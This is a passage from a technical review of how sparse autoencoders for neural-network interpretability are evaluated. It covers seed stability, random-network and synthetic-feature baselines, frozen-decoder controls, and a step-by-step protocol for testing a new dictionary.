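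Discarding every unstable feature would remove rare features first. Song and colleagues warn that this could affect features for minority groups, languages with little text and infrequent behaviors.

### Stable latents that come from the method

A new seed changes only the starting weights, so any bias in the training objective remains. If the objective favors a composite over two separate latents, it does so in every run. For example, Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested. Even useless latents can return. The rarely active latents that Nanda couldn't interpret had almost the same encoder direction in a second run.

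Choosing $k$ by stability could lead researchers to set it too low. In the SAEs of Lim and colleagues, the stable share was 64% at $k = 64$, 56% at $k = 128$ and 3% at $k = 256$, where most latents were dead. A researcher who wanted the most reproducible dictionary would choose the lowest value. But if that value is too low, the latents mix correlated features. The correlations come from the data, so runs with different seeds should learn similar mixtures. Song and colleagues warn that high agreement with poor reconstruction can indicate that $k$ is too low.

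The search for stable latents can also conflict with the search for duplicates. When Lim and colleagues tried to predict from a single run which latents would return, the best single predictor was a latent's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Latents with close neighbors returned more often, though the researchers had expected isolated latents to be more stable. A penalty on similar directions would push these stable latents apart. Near-duplicates were rare in these dictionaries, so the stable latents were mostly related rather than redundant.

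Some agreement between runs comes from the experimental setup. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all trained every run on the same data in the same order, which Lim and colleagues think probably raises agreement. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that its SAEs also shared a seed for their starting weights, so latents that match across layers may be similar partly because of this common starting point. A stricter comparison would vary the data order and the type of SAE as well as the seed, though all types are still trained for sparse reconstruction.

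## What random and synthetic baselines show about the tests

A control can sometimes expose a fault that retraining with a new seed can't, because every run shares it. In a control, researchers apply the same test to a case where they already know the answer. They can test a network or dictionary that has learned nothing, such as the coin-flip dictionary in the sparse-probing example, to see what score is possible without learning. They can also use data with known features to check whether high scores go with correct latents.

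A control shows only the effect of what it removes. Randomizing the network's weights removes what the network learned but keeps the text, the architecture and the training of the SAE. Randomizing the SAE's weights leaves the trained network intact. Much of the disagreement over random baselines is about what they leave in place.

### Networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each network:

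- the trained network
- a network with every weight replaced by random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- the network as it was before training
- the trained network with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurred.

In the last version, the activations carry no information about which words the text contains, so descriptions of its latents should predict nothing.

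A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the descriptions by fuzzing. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and randomized networks overlapped, while the version with fresh vectors scored near chance. Explained variance was also often similar for trained and randomized networks. In the smallest models, the randomized networks had lower fuzzing scores than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that interpretation scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

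Heap and colleagues could better distinguish trained from randomized networks by measuring how widely each latent's activation was spread across tokens. They added up the latent's activation on each distinct token and computed the entropy of these totals. The entropy is 0 bits if the latent responds to a single token and 2 bits if it responds equally to four. In trained networks, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In randomized networks it stayed low because most latents in every layer responded to only one or a few tokens.

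Entropy alone can't measure quality, since the version with fresh vectors had high entropy throughout even though its latents responded to many tokens without any pattern. Only the trained network had both high entropy in late layers and good descriptions.

Tests of properties that a network has to compute can separate trained from random networks much more clearly. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Karvonen and colleagues tested dictionaries for networks trained on chess moves. The best dictionaries scored 0.48 for latents that matched board properties and 0.85 for reconstructing the board. Dictionaries for a network with random weights scored 0.11 and 0.01.

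One board reconstruction score was misleading. Dictionaries for layer 1 scored 0.52, although linear probes found little information about the board in that layer. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, so their positions were easy to guess. When the researchers left out those squares, the score fell to 0.01.

### How structure in the text survives

Even an untrained network passes on the identity of a token. The word "cat" has the same embedding wherever it occurs, even if that embedding is random, and the residual stream carries it forward. A latent that detects the resulting direction activates on "cat" and little else, so a language model can describe it almost perfectly.

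Heap and colleagues give the algebra for one layer. Suppose its input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ holds a few active features, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon.$$

The output contains the same sparse features $z$ with new directions $WD$. An SAE may therefore find them even if $W$ is random.

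Random networks may also make their inputs look sparser. In a toy experiment, SAEs used far sparser codes to reconstruct data with sparse features than to reconstruct Gaussian noise. The difference was much smaller after both kinds of data had passed through a small random network, so some of the sparsity came from the network rather than the input. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in language models. The version with fresh vectors suggests that sparsity from the architecture isn't enough for good descriptions, which also need a consistent link between tokens and activations.

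A "cat" latent from a random network matches real structure in the activations, so it isn't spurious by every standard, but it isn't evidence of something the network learned.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used both known features and random SAE weights. The synthetic data had 3,200 features with random directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, matching the data's feature count and average sparsity.

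In one setting, every feature was present in 0.625% of inputs. In the other, frequencies ranged from about three in a million to 6%. The table shows the share of features for which some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8:

| SAE type | Equal frequencies | Varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

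With equal frequencies, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. With varied frequencies, all four explained about 71%, although TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others.

Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK leaves less room for alternative codes because it sets a fixed limit on the number of active latents for every input. TopK's success is still surprising, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's theorem implies that it should mix features whenever an input contains more than $k$ of them. However, features can be mixed a good deal and still pass the 0.8 threshold.

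The percentages for varied frequencies count rare and common features equally. If an SAE recovered features strictly in order of frequency, the most common 8% would account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. The TopK dictionary may therefore represent nearly everything in a typical input but be little help to a researcher looking for a rare behavior.

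These data are also unusually crowded. If all features have strength 1, the dot product with an inactive feature's direction contains interference from the 20 active features, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$. About 40 of the 3,180 inactive features would then have a dot product above 1, the value for an active feature without interference. A plain dot product therefore could not reliably identify the 20 active features, even with perfect directions. If Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 features with random directions and 160 were active, only about five inactive ones would have a dot product that high. Failure on the synthetic data therefore doesn't imply the same failure rate in a language model.

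### SynthSAEBench

Features in text are not independent, so *SynthSAEBench* adds correlation and hierarchy. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Of these, 10,880 form 128 trees, with three levels below the root and four children per parent. A child can be active only when its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together. The features' average similarity to their nearest neighbor is about 0.15. The paper estimates that a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B would have the same average.

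With 4,096 latents, BatchTopK and JumpReLU were nearly tied, behind the Matryoshka SAEs. When the benchmark packed the features into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit explained more variance but matched the features even less well. It used accidental overlaps between directions to reduce the error. The designs ranked in broadly the same order with deeper trees and stronger correlations, but SAEs with an L1 penalty matched the features best when the strength of each feature varied widely.

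The best SAE latents detected their features with an average F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression trained with labels on the same activations reached 0.974. Part of this gap may come from the narrow dictionary, which has one latent for every four features. Every feature in this benchmark exists and has its own direction, so SAEs can do worse than ordinary probes even when no features are missing. The gap that Kantamneni and colleagues found in language models is therefore not evidence that those models lack the features.

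Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on this benchmark and got a different ranking. With $k = 100$, the average best similarity was 0.825 for TopK and 0.375 for Matryoshka, which came last. The *SynthSAEBench* paper did not test TopK. The two comparisons must also have used different widths, because 4,096 latents couldn't reach an average of 0.825 over 16,384 features. Doing best in one synthetic setting is therefore weak evidence that a design will do best in another.

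### Three frozen baselines

For language models, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which some weights stayed at or near their random starting values:

- The frozen decoder keeps random decoder directions, while the encoder trains normally.
- The frozen encoder keeps random encoder weights, while the thresholds and the decoder train.
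- The soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

They trained these SAEs on 500 million tokens, using activations from two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B. The table gives results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma at an L0 of 160. The random directions in the frozen decoder follow the covariance of the activations, so they favor the directions in which activations vary most.

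| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretation | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | – | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretation score above 0.7.

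According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretation (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline matches them on all three. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse on RAVEL, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does worse at probing. With five latents instead of one, the soft-frozen decoder reaches only about two thirds of the trained SAE's accuracy above chance.

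Across all sites and designs, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a nonsignificant result doesn't show that two SAEs perform equally well.

The other two sites reveal little about editing. Trained SAEs scored 0.51 on layer 19 of Gemma and 0.53 on Llama, and all the baselines scored between 0.48 and 0.52. An intervention that changes nothing scores about 0.5 on RAVEL, so the test could barely separate good dictionaries from bad ones at these sites.

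### What the frozen baselines can still learn

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) comes closest to a reply. It shuffled the decoder directions of a published SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent was active on the same inputs as before but added the wrong vector. A second control had entirely random weights and the same L0 as the original.

| SAE | Probing, 5 latents | Interpretation | RAVEL |
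|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled directions | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| Random weights | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

Probing and interpretation scores depend only on when latents are active, so shuffling the decoder did not affect them. This explains much of the frozen decoder's success, since the encoder can still learn which inputs contain a feature even though the decoder's directions stay random. When the encoder was random too, all the scores fell clearly. The scores therefore do reflect learning, but without a trained SAE for comparison, the random SAE's probing accuracy of 0.744 could easily be mistaken for a modest success.

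The soft-frozen decoder can also learn more than its name suggests. If $r$ is the starting direction and $f$ is a feature direction perpendicular to it, the constraint allows

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f.$$

This direction has a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 0.6 is almost 30 standard deviations above chance. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of a given feature direction falling within the allowed range of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. This rules out an exact match but not a similarity of 0.6.

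Under one of the stricter limits, 0.95, the learned component can have a length of at most 0.31. Explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, single-latent probing from 0.659 to 0.637 and RAVEL from 0.728 to 0.681. The small drops in the last two scores support the claim that they depend little on the quality of the directions, but even this decoder is partly learned.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary training is similar to the soft-frozen version, and that most of its performance comes from small adjustments to random directions. After 5% of training, one SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to where they started.

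The agreement between seeds suggests that many latents move well beyond the soft-frozen limit later in training. If two runs start from unrelated directions and each latent can learn a component of length at most 0.6, two latents that learn exactly the same component will have a similarity of only about $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$. But Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of latents in two SAEs for Llama 3 8B matched at 0.7 or more.

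### Weak tests and unreal features

If a dictionary and its control get the same score on a test, the score doesn't indicate whether the dictionary learned features. Korznikov and colleagues likewise describe their results as a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs. Only a test that detects real features when they are present could provide evidence that the dictionary failed to learn them.

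The true features of synthetic data are known, so test scores can be checked against them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* trained 35 SAEs on the data of *SynthSAEBench* and compared their test scores with how well their latents matched the true features. Sparse probing ranked the SAEs fairly well, but it was often too easy. With 16 latents, probing accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

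The test that removes a misleading cue from a classifier did worse. In the standard form of the test, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test removed 50 or more latents, better dictionaries tended to score lower. On real activations, scores sometimes fell as training continued. The cue-removal scores that Jin and colleagues reported for C²R and Matryoshka SAEs therefore deserve less weight than their absorption rates.

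Several other tests do separate trained dictionaries from random ones. Shi and colleagues report that a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained SAEs in an experiment by Makelov and colleagues, which used small edits to control how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used latents to match equivalent terms in different databases. As a baseline, it replaced the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity. On biomedical terms, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher, on a scale where 1 means the correct match always ranks first. The random encoder did worse than the raw activations on every task.

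*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses a different kind of baseline, a dictionary of 16,000 directions built without training on any text. The directions come from the matrix that converts a network's final activations into token predictions. This dictionary reached 92–100% of a trained SAE's above-chance probing accuracy, so good probing results don't require sparse dictionary learning. But the network learned that matrix during training, so the directions may well correspond to features.

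### Controls for single latents

Most of these baselines concern a dictionary's average score, but Neeraj and Sarkar (2026), in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?*, tried to certify individual latents. They studied a network that classifies sprays of particles from simulated proton collisions, and trained the same SAEs on two controls. The first was activations from an untrained network. The second was the trained network's activations with each of the 128 coordinates shuffled separately across inputs, which preserves each coordinate's values but destroys the relationships between coordinates.

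To pass, a latent had to meet three conditions:

1. Removing it changes the network's output more than removing a comparable control does.
2. It follows known physical quantities more closely than control latents that are active equally often.
3. It has a match with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in an SAE with another seed, and the dictionary's overall match rate is higher than in both controls.

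For the first condition, the researchers initially compared latents with random directions equally likely to point anywhere. Between 9% and 63% of ordinary latents passed, although a correct test should pass only 5% of latents that have no special effect. Most random directions probably missed the small part of the activation space that affects the output, so almost any latent looked important. With this baseline, 58 latents passed all three conditions.

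They then required each latent to beat both random directions drawn from the covariance of the activations and latents from the shuffled control. Under this stricter test, at most about 1% of control latents passed. In the later of two layers, 7.5% of the trained network's latents passed the test of effects, compared with under 0.4% in either control. For physical quantities, 14.8% passed, compared with 4.1% in the shuffled control and 0.05% in the untrained one.

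The trained network's latents as a group therefore reflect something it learned. But after correction for the thousands of latents tested, no individual latent passed all three conditions. Part of the reason is that 4,999 random draws can't give a p-value below 0.0002, so in a set of 10,000 latents, at least 40 would have to reach that value before the correction accepted any. The latents also didn't reappear reliably with new seeds, even with five times as much training data.

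SAEs trained on shuffled activations often had more matching latents between seeds than SAEs trained on real activations. In one setting, 74% of the latents from shuffled data reappeared across seeds, probably because shuffling the coordinates pushes SAEs toward individual neurons, which are the same in every run. Tests of agreement between seeds therefore need their own control.

### A protocol for a new dictionary

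Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE, and reporting the difference on each test separately. Combined with the other controls, this gives the following procedure:

1. Decide in advance what to claim, which tests could support it and how large a difference would count.
2. Train the SAE design on synthetic data with correlated and hierarchical features. Measure how many features it recovers, including rare ones. An SAE for *SynthSAEBench* trains in 15–20 minutes on one GPU.
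3. Shuffle the trained SAE's decoder directions and repeat every test. If a score doesn't change, don't use it as evidence about directions. This requires no training.
4. Run the tests on an SAE with random weights and the same L0, to find the score that comes without learning.
5. Train the frozen baselines. Report the fully frozen versions separately from the soft-frozen one, and state how large a component each direction could learn.
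6. Train the same SAE on a randomized copy of the network whose weights have the original means and variances. Only differences from this control can count as evidence of what the network learned.
7. Use at least three seeds for the SAE and for every control, and compare agreement between seeds in both.
8. Measure the noise of each test by repeating it on one SAE. With five repetitions, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* recommends trusting a difference between two single scores only if it exceeds 3.9 times their standard deviation. For single-latent probing this was 0.035, more than the 0.03 between the probing scores in the summary of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.
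9. For claims about individual latents, compare each one with random directions that follow the covariance of the activations and with control latents that are active equally often. Check how many control latents pass the same test, and correct for the number of latents tested.

Steps 3 and 4 take little enough compute to run on any published dictionary. Steps 5 and 6 take much more, since each SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments took about 12 hours on one GPU. A researcher who only wants to use one latent as a detector can skip the decoder controls and focus on held-out data and missed cases. The randomized network and the tests of effects matter most for a claim about how the network computes something.
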